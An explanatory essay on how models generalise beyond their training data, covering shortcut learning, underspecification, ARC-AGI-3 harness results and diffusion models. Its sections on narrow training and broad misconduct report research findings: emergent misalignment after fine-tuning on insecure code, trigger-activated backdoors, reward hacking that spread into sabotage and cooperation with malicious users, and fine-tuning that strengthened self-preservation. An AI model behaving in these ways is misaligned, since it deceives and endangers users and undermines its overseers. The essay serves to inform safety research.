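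A model can recombine facts more easily when they are in its prompt than when they are stored in its parameters. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can readily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared the two cases directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) by giving a model the same invented information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The model generally handled reversals and simple deductions more flexibly when the information was in the prompt. They then put the training documents in the model's prompt, had it draw such inferences from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. The model generalised better after fine-tuning on this expanded data.

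### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when the rules change

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested which form of later training copes better with a changed rule. In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, an 8 and two 3s, the model could use 10 + 8 + 3 + 3 under the training rule. Under the new rule that sum comes to 27, so the model had to find something like (13 − 8 + 3) × 3. In the second task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

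Starting from the same model, the researchers continued either with fine-tuning on correct solutions or with reinforcement learning. These are the results under the changed rules, for the versions of the tasks in text:

| Task | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Street navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

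Fine-tuning almost destroyed the model's ability to navigate with the new directions. The gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the losses from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also needed some fine-tuning first, because the untuned model did not reliably produce answers in a format the verifier could score.

Later work traced much of the difference to the training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues pointed out that if every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the statement and still get every answer right. When they fine-tuned models on prompts with varied rules, in the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the models followed rules that were not in the training data. When the training solutions also included written reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning.

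*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), by Hangzhan Jin and colleagues, also qualifies the claim about reinforcement learning. Performance on changed rules peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined. Reinforcement learning afterwards mostly restored the lost performance rather than creating a fundamentally better ability. These studies give little support to the idea that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Prompt variety and when training stops seem to explain much of what Chu and colleagues observed.

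### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Most tests of in-context learning supply the examples, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires a model to produce its own by acting. The model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to discover both over a series of increasingly hard levels. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games. They also considered two new games too similar if one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

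There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the designers deliberately made the private set harder and different in kind. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games. The score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the model's, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

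At least two people with no preparation solved each game in full. This doesn't mean a typical person scores 100%. Many did not finish, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the human testers averaged 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often noticed what a single action did but could not combine these observations to work out how the game worked. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took one game for the arcade game Breakout because the two looked loosely similar, and spent its actions following the wrong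 rules.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes screens to a model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions:

- The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies.
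- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the history becomes too long, it condenses the earlier part.

The difference matters because everything a model learns about a game has to stay in its prompt. OpenAI found that with the standard set-up, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh after every action. That set-up also dropped the oldest material once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 screens. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

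Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning it did before acting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% on the private games with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for models released within months of each other. The Provider Adapter result is arguably more relevant for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. With that harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions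 than people even after they could solve the games.

It is harder to tell how far these games lay beyond Astra's training examples. The Foundation believes that developers had trained their models heavily on tasks like the static grid puzzles in its two earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the reasoning behind its correct solutions. The evidence in *ARC-AGI-3* is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the puzzles were in the model's training data, but not that anyone generated millions more. OpenAI had also told the Foundation that it trained the version of o3 tested in 2024 on 75% of the first benchmark's public training puzzles.

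No comparable evidence has emerged that Astra trained on imitations of the new games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states in a footnote that the harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but the footnote does not cover the training data, and neither does ARC Prize's analysis of Astra. Simple memorisation of the public games cannot explain Astra's results on the private ones, but practice on many other generated grid games could still have taught Astra how to explore such games and infer their rules.

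Some evidence suggests that earlier models already had much of the necessary ability. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a score of about 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing either model's parameters. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened and use it to plan. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with the second model and kept the better score. A harness can also work on some games and not others. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

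The games are also more orderly than most situations outside a benchmark. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, so an agent that has worked out the rules can predict exactly what each action will do.

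## What a model learns when its examples fit several rules

A set of training examples usually fits more than one rule. Pomerleau's dirt-road network could steer by the ditch because, on its training drive, following the ditch and following the road required the same steering. The two rules required different steering only when the van drove the other way. Rules that agree on the training examples will also mostly agree on a test set from the same mix, so an ordinary test score does not show which rule a model has learned.

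### A marker that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays, and half the patients have the disease. A shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis in 95% of images, at this hospital and everywhere else. A letter printed in the corner matches it in 98% of the training images, because the hospital uses a particular machine for its sickest patients. At other hospitals the letter matches the diagnosis 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Assume the shadow's errors are independent of the letter's.

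The letter and the shadow disagree in 6.8% of the training images. The letter is right and the shadow wrong in 4.9% of the images (0.98 × 0.05), while the shadow is right and the letter wrong in 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02). The letter is therefore correct in 72% of the disagreements, so the most accurate possible model for this mix always follows the letter.

| Model | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy elsewhere |
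|---|---|---|
| Follows the letter | 98% | 50% |
| Follows the shadow | 95% | 95% |

A developer who compared the two models on held-out images from the same hospital would pick the wrong one, and would not see the mistake in the model's confidence either. If the model weighs both features correctly for the training mix, it is 99.9% confident when they agree and 72% confident when they disagree. At other hospitals, it is right 95% of the time when the features agree but only 5% of the time when they disagree.

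Of 1,000 training images, only 20 have a misleading letter. If the developer adds 32 more of these, the letter's accuracy falls just below 95% and the shadow becomes the better predictor. The model may still rely on the letter, because training tends to favour simple solutions and a printed letter is easier to detect than a faint shadow. A large network could also learn the letter and memorise the exceptions.

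### Chest X-rays and the marks of a hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

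The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Smaller networks generalised no better. Counting outside images as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of the disease did not help either.

Maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image by more than the letters did, and none lowered the odds for the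 positive image by as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

The networks had also learned some real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, it altered the lungs as well as the letters. But they concluded that real signs accounted for only a minority of the performance.

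They expected fewer shortcuts in another dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from the same region of Spain. But networks trained on it also did well on held-out images from it and badly on images from elsewhere. Even a good result at an outside hospital can mislead, because some shortcuts work in both places. Patient positioning, for example, differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Removing the printed letters would not solve the problem, because other shortcuts would remain. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts.

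### Equal test scores, different models

The hospital marks raised the networks' test scores, so training favoured rules that used them. In other cases several rules score equally well, and chance partly determines which one a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when the models behave differently on data from outside that distribution.

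They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single model pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

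| Test images | ResNet-50 | Deviation | BiT | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on altered ones. But the random seed explains only a small part of the failure, because all the copies lost most of their accuracy on pixelated images and differed from one another by only a few points.

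The seed can matter more in medicine, where a few percentage points of accuracy affect many patients. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model with different random seeds to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one, so the reliability a clinic with that camera got would depend on which copy the developer released.

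Pretraining a language model also involves a random seed, set before anyone has chosen the fine-tuning task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial parameters and the order of their data. The training text was geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as an arbitrary code, so a model had to infer the map from these facts.

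Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The median model scored 89% on new questions of the same kind. Accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%, although the final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. Just two of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among those 15, so choosing models by pretraining loss would not have helped much.

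The difference lay in how the models represented the cities. In another version of the experiment, Yang and Park gave the network each city's true coordinates throughout training, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17%. They also trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activity of a good one, which raised the poor models' later accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs had no such effect. So two models can give nearly the same answers during pretraining but differ in what they can later learn. The size of the seed's effect in commercial language models is unknown, because pretraining such a model hundreds of times would be far too expensive.

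### Shortcuts in the surrounding text

When a language model works through a problem in steps, everything it has written remains in its context. Some of that text may predict the next step without being a reason for it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared this standard arrangement with one that isolates each subproblem. In the second arrangement, the model starts a new text containing only the subproblem, solves it there and passes back the answer.

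Suppose a model must evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. When the model squares 4, its input contains the whole calculation in the standard arrangement but only "square(4)" in the isolated one.

Yang and colleagues prove that reading the full text, rather than each subproblem alone, can do harm. They measure a rule's length by the number of bits needed to describe it, much as in the compression bound. Suppose a rule that reads the full text fits every training example and is shorter than any rule that fits them by reading only the subproblems. Then, for at least one subproblem in the training data, the rule answers correctly in the original text but incorrectly when the subproblem appears by itself.

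The proof is by contradiction:

1. Assume that the full-text rule also answers every training subproblem correctly when it appears alone.
2. Then the same rule, shown only the subproblems, fits all the training examples.
3. It is therefore a rule that works from the subproblems alone, and it is no longer than before.
4. But every such rule was supposed to be longer, so the assumption is false.

A model that can read only the subproblem cannot fail in this way, because the surrounding text cannot change its answer. This guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. The theorem also does not establish how often a shorter full-text rule exists, or whether gradient descent would find it.

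The experiments show that small transformers do find such rules when they are available. Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training text of six versions of the arithmetic task, then broke the link between the shortcut and the answer in the test. Three of the versions were:

| Planted shortcut | Full text, link intact | Full text, link broken | Isolated, link broken |
|---|---|---|---|
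| A value returned deep in the calculation equals the answer | 100% | 7.0% | 87.3% |
| A hidden intermediate number gives the answer | 99.7% | 0.3% | 86.0% |
| The answer's position in the text, odd or even, gives it away | 100% | 9.7% | 99.7% |

Across the six versions, the full-text models gave the shortcut's answer in 70–99% of the test cases where the link was broken. They had learned the planted rule and applied it consistently.

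Isolation also helped when nobody had planted a shortcut. Both kinds of model scored close to 100% on calculations up to the maximum length in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times that length, the full-text model scored 14.2% and the isolated one 99.6%. A long calculation contains many short subproblems, and most of these resembled ones the isolated model had been trained on. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% on calculations more than five times the maximum length, where some of the subproblems were longer than any in training.

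The training data in these experiments marked where each subproblem began and ended and contained everything needed to solve it. In ordinary writing or code, it is much harder to tell which earlier text matters, and a system that hides too much will remove information the model needs.

### The agent that ran right

For a system that acts, the competing rules can amount to different goals. In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents were correctly rewarded only for reaching the coin, but running to the right earned the reward just as reliably. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end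 of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but gets little reward because it behaves as though it were pursuing a different goal. One formal definition requires that the reward be low and that the agent's movements be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed program with no goal. Researchers could calculate these probabilities in a small grid world, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

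A success rate alone can hide which rule a model learned. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding obstacles.

"Running right" was only one possible description of what the agent had learned. Because the training levels all ended at a wall, it might have learned to head for the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so it was not heading for the wall. The part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different wrong rule from the same training. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and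 the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice contradicts the examples.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Examples of how a language model should behave can also fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. This is called emergent misalignment.

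The training examples showed an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. They fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "harm the user". A control experiment supports this explanation. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the broad misconduct did not appear. The code was just as insecure, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Those models misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would not have detected the problem.

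Harmless examples can have similarly broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. They trained another model on personal details, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. Each detail was harmless on its own, so a filter that checked the examples one by one would have passed them all, but the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

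The same paper describes a model fine-tuned only on the good intentions of the Terminator in the later films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The fine-tuning examples did not contain this behaviour. The model combined the pattern in them with what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

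Anthropic researchers found comparable effects in reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program report that its tests have passed when they haven't. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), the researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt to sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded. The researchers then gave it safety training with ordinary chat prompts, which also fitted both a broad rule about good behaviour and a narrower one about chats. This corrected the model's behaviour in chats but not in tasks where it worked as an agent.

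The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. When cheating is permitted, the examples no longer fit the rule "do what you are not supposed to do". Daniel Tan and colleagues and Nevan Wichers and colleagues had introduced this technique, called inoculation prompting, in two earlier papers. They suggest that asking for the behaviour makes it less surprising to the model, so training changes the model's general character less. The method limits how much a bad habit affects other behaviour, but developers still have to remove the habit itself.

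### Predicting how conduct will spread

Developers would like to know these side effects before they train a model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness, power-seeking and self-preservation. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and recorded how the other 23 changed. Another language model scored the models' answers.

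They compared each forecast with the measured changes using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts the changes in exactly the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
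| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |

The best way to forecast these changes is to try the same training on another model first. This could save a developer from spoiling an expensive model, but a correlation of 0.71 still leaves many individual changes in the wrong order. That figure may also be too high, since two of the three models were the same model before and after later training. Forecasts made by reasoning about the training data were much less accurate. Even with access to the definitions and test questions for every trait, Opus 5.5's best forecasts got the direction of change right only 64% of the time.

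The third row of the table shows that much of the change had little to do with the trait in the examples. Almost any fine-tuning moved one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, back towards the character it had before its developer trained it as an assistant. It became more willing to carry out harmful requests and less caring towards users. Even examples that Hunter and colleagues designed to teach no particular trait moved it somewhat in that direction.

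Some effects of benign training would have been hard to predict. Fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning on claims of sentience strengthened self-preservation. In hindsight, the models may have inferred that a cooperative assistant agrees to requests and that a being with feelings has something to lose. But any answer in ordinary language shows several traits at once, so the study cannot separate the effects of what the models inferred about cooperation from the effects of whatever else was in the examples. The study also used only one run for each combination of model, method and trait.

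Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic have proposed a general explanation, the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and later training makes some of them more probable than others. Training on insecure code would then make a malicious character more probable, along with that character's other habits. The results of Hunter and colleagues partly support this explanation, because the traits fell into three clusters that appeared in all three models and somewhat resembled human personality. However, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples had different side effects even when both targeted the same trait, which the explanation does not account for.

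### Data and tests that separate the rules

The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the rules disagree. Langosco and colleagues found that in CoinRun, placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and more random levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it.

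Other shortcuts can take much more variety to remove. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agent kept heading for the corner until that area was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably there. Variety does not help if the rules still agree on every example. The original CoinRun levels differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

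Tests can separate the rules in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A stratified test reports scores separately for groups within an ordinary test set, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training distribution in a known way, such as pixelated images or photographs from a new camera.
- A contrastive test changes one feature of an example and compares the answers before and after. DeGrave's swap of the printed letters is one.

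In the example of the two hospitals, an ordinary test set of 1,000 images contains 20 with a misleading letter. The model that follows the letter scores 98% on the whole set but 0% on those 20, while the model that follows the shadow scores about 95% on both. For language models, Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on benign examples. These tests should also include the kinds of task the model will perform, because in the Anthropic results good behaviour in chats did not carry over to work as an agent.

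All of these tests require someone to suspect the shortcut beforehand. When nobody does, a developer can get some help from training several copies with different seeds and counting how often they disagree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Pairs of D'Amour's ResNets gave different answers to 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Part of that rise occurred because the two sets contain different kinds of object. On ordinary photographs of the object types that also appear in ObjectNet, the pairs disagreed about 25% of the time, so disagreement still roughly doubled in the unfamiliar settings. But the method finds only rules on which the copies differ, so it would miss a wrong diagnosis that every copy made by reading the hospital's letters.

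## How models generate new situations

Recorded data often contains few examples that separate a real rule from a shortcut, but developers can use a model to generate more. The model uses its training examples to learn a probability distribution, an estimate of how probable each possible text, image or video is, and then draws new items from it at random.

### Drawing one word at a time

A language model writes by randomly sampling one token after another. Suppose it has to continue "That morning the road was", and only three words are possible: "dry" with a probability of 60%, "wet" with 30% and "icy" with 10%. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "dry" if the number is below 0.6, "wet" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "icy" if it is higher. It adds the word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next word.

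Pretraining moves these probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text, because the average loss is lowest when the two match. Developers can change the probabilities afterwards with a setting called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum, so they add up to 1 again.

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
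| dry | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| wet | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| icy | 2% | 10% | 19% |

In 1,000 generated texts, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the number of icy roads from about 100 to about 22, so it is a poor choice for a developer who wants rare situations. A temperature of 2 would raise the number to about 193, but it would also raise the probability of every other unlikely word, and in a real vocabulary most of those words are wrong.

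Sampling from a model can produce combinations that were not in its training text. Suppose no training text mentions an icy bridge, and the model treats ice and bridges as unrelated. If it gives ice a probability of 10% and a bridge 5%, then 0.5% of its texts will contain an icy bridge. The situation is realistic, but its frequency comes from treating ice and bridges as unrelated. Bridges freeze sooner than the roads on either side, so the true figure is probably higher.

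### Turning noise into images

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds random noise to the pixels of each training image. The noise ranges from a light grain to static that hides the picture completely. The developer trains a network, called a denoiser, to recover the original image. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the original.

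The trained network can then generate an image from nothing but noise:

1. The program fills an image with random values.
2. The network estimates the clean image behind them.
3. The program moves the noisy image a small step towards that estimate.
4. It repeats the last two steps at lower and lower noise levels until no noise remains.

When an image is very noisy, many originals could have produced it. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those originals, weighted by how probable each one is. Early estimates are therefore blurred, and detail appears as the noise falls. A different random start leads to a different image.

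This method raises a puzzle that a one-pixel image can illustrate. Suppose the training set has two images, one black (−1) and one white (1), and the current noisy value is 0.5.

- When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the original was white with a probability of 73%, and the best estimate is 0.46.
- When the standard deviation has dropped to 0.5, the same value gives white a probability of 98%, and the best estimate is 0.96.

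Each step towards white makes white more probable, which moves the next estimate closer to white, until the process ends at exactly 1. It ends at −1 if it starts from a negative value, so a perfect denoiser never generates grey.

For whole images too, the best estimate is a weighted average of the training images, and as the noise falls, a single image gets nearly all the weight. A network that minimised its training loss completely would therefore only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality must come from a failure to reach the training objective. This does not explain why the new images look like sensible pictures.

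### Images assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a window of surrounding pixels and use the same weights everywhere. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It matches the window around each pixel to patches from any position in any training image, so distant parts of a generated picture can come from different training images.

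Their simplest case is a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. A perfect denoiser would generate only those two. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, every pixel still ends up black or white, but it only has to match most of the nine pixels in its window. A white stripe two pixels wide on black satisfies this rule, because each pixel in the stripe has six white pixels in its window, while a lone white pixel breaks it. In an image 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap round, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone satisfy the rule.

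Kamb and Ganguli then gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks. On four collections of small images (digits, clothes, faces and CIFAR-10), the formula predicted the networks' individual pictures with a median r² of roughly 0.9 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. They had to take one setting from the trained networks, the size of the window, which shrinks as the noise falls.

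The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels across, so one part of the picture can become a leg even though there are already two elsewhere.

Larger generators often include attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions matched the network's images with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the patches that the formula predicted. Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of how attention does this, so their explanation is much stronger for small convolutional networks than for commercial generators.

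### Separate training sets, nearly the same faces

If a model assembles pictures from pieces of its training images, we might expect a different training set to give different pictures. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then started both from the same noise.

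When two networks were each trained on a separate set of up to 100 face photographs, they generated near copies of their own training images. With 1,000 photographs each, the results still resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000 each, the two networks generated nearly the same faces as each other, and these no longer resembled the photographs in either set. The shared faces can only have come from regularities that both sets contained, which is strong evidence that the networks had learned about faces in general.

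This is weaker evidence that the networks had learned the true distribution of faces. Both sets came from one collection and shared its gaps, and both networks had the same design, so they could make the same errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found one such error. Their networks remove noise by keeping patterns that follow an image's contours, which works well for photographs. On artificial images for which other patterns would have been best, the networks still partly relied on contour-following patterns and removed noise less well.

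The experiment also shows that a convolutional design does not by itself prevent copying. The networks were U-Nets, which are convolutional but can combine information from a much larger area than a small patch, and they copied the smaller sets.

### Why copying starts late

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that the length of training also matters. They trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and checked the output during training. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

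A network with 4 million parameters generated good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. It began to copy training images after roughly 300 steps for every image in the set, so a network with 1,000 training images starts to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one with 10,000 after about 3 million. A developer who stops training after the faces become good but before copying begins gets good new faces, although the network has the capacity to memorise. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the faces were good.

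Larger training sets still delayed copying when Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set in every step, so that all the networks had processed each of their images equally often. This ruled out the possibility that networks with small training sets copy sooner because they usually process each image more often.

The likely cause is the shape of the function the network has to learn. In the one-pixel example, the perfect denoiser's output at low noise jumps from −1 to 1 as the noisy value passes zero. With thousands of images, the perfect denoiser has many such jumps. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth function that ignores the individual jumps is close to the right one for the whole distribution. As the number of images grows, the exact function becomes more irregular and the network takes longer to fit it, until above a certain number a given network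 cannot fit it at all.

Doubling the network's width halved both times, so a larger model produces good images sooner but also copies sooner. The networks had at most 16 million parameters, and most of the tests used a simpler optimiser than the one most developers use. Bonnaire and colleagues also cite studies in which the commercial generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

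### Worlds that respond to actions

A video generator produces a fixed clip. A world model also takes an action as input, such as a turn to the left, and predicts what the environment will look like next. In symbols, it estimates

P(next frame | earlier frames, action)

and draws a frame from that distribution. The new frame becomes one of the earlier frames, the user or a program chooses another action, and the cycle repeats. The procedure resembles a language model's, with frames in place of words and with someone else's actions between the draws.

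Google DeepMind's Genie 3 does this for scenes that a user describes in words. It generates 24 frames per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*), and each new frame depends on up to a minute of earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Genie 3 stores no map or three-dimensional model of the scene, so when a user turns away from a tree and back again, the model has to predict the tree from earlier frames. DeepMind tests its agent SIMA in these worlds, and Waymo has built a driving simulator on Genie 3.

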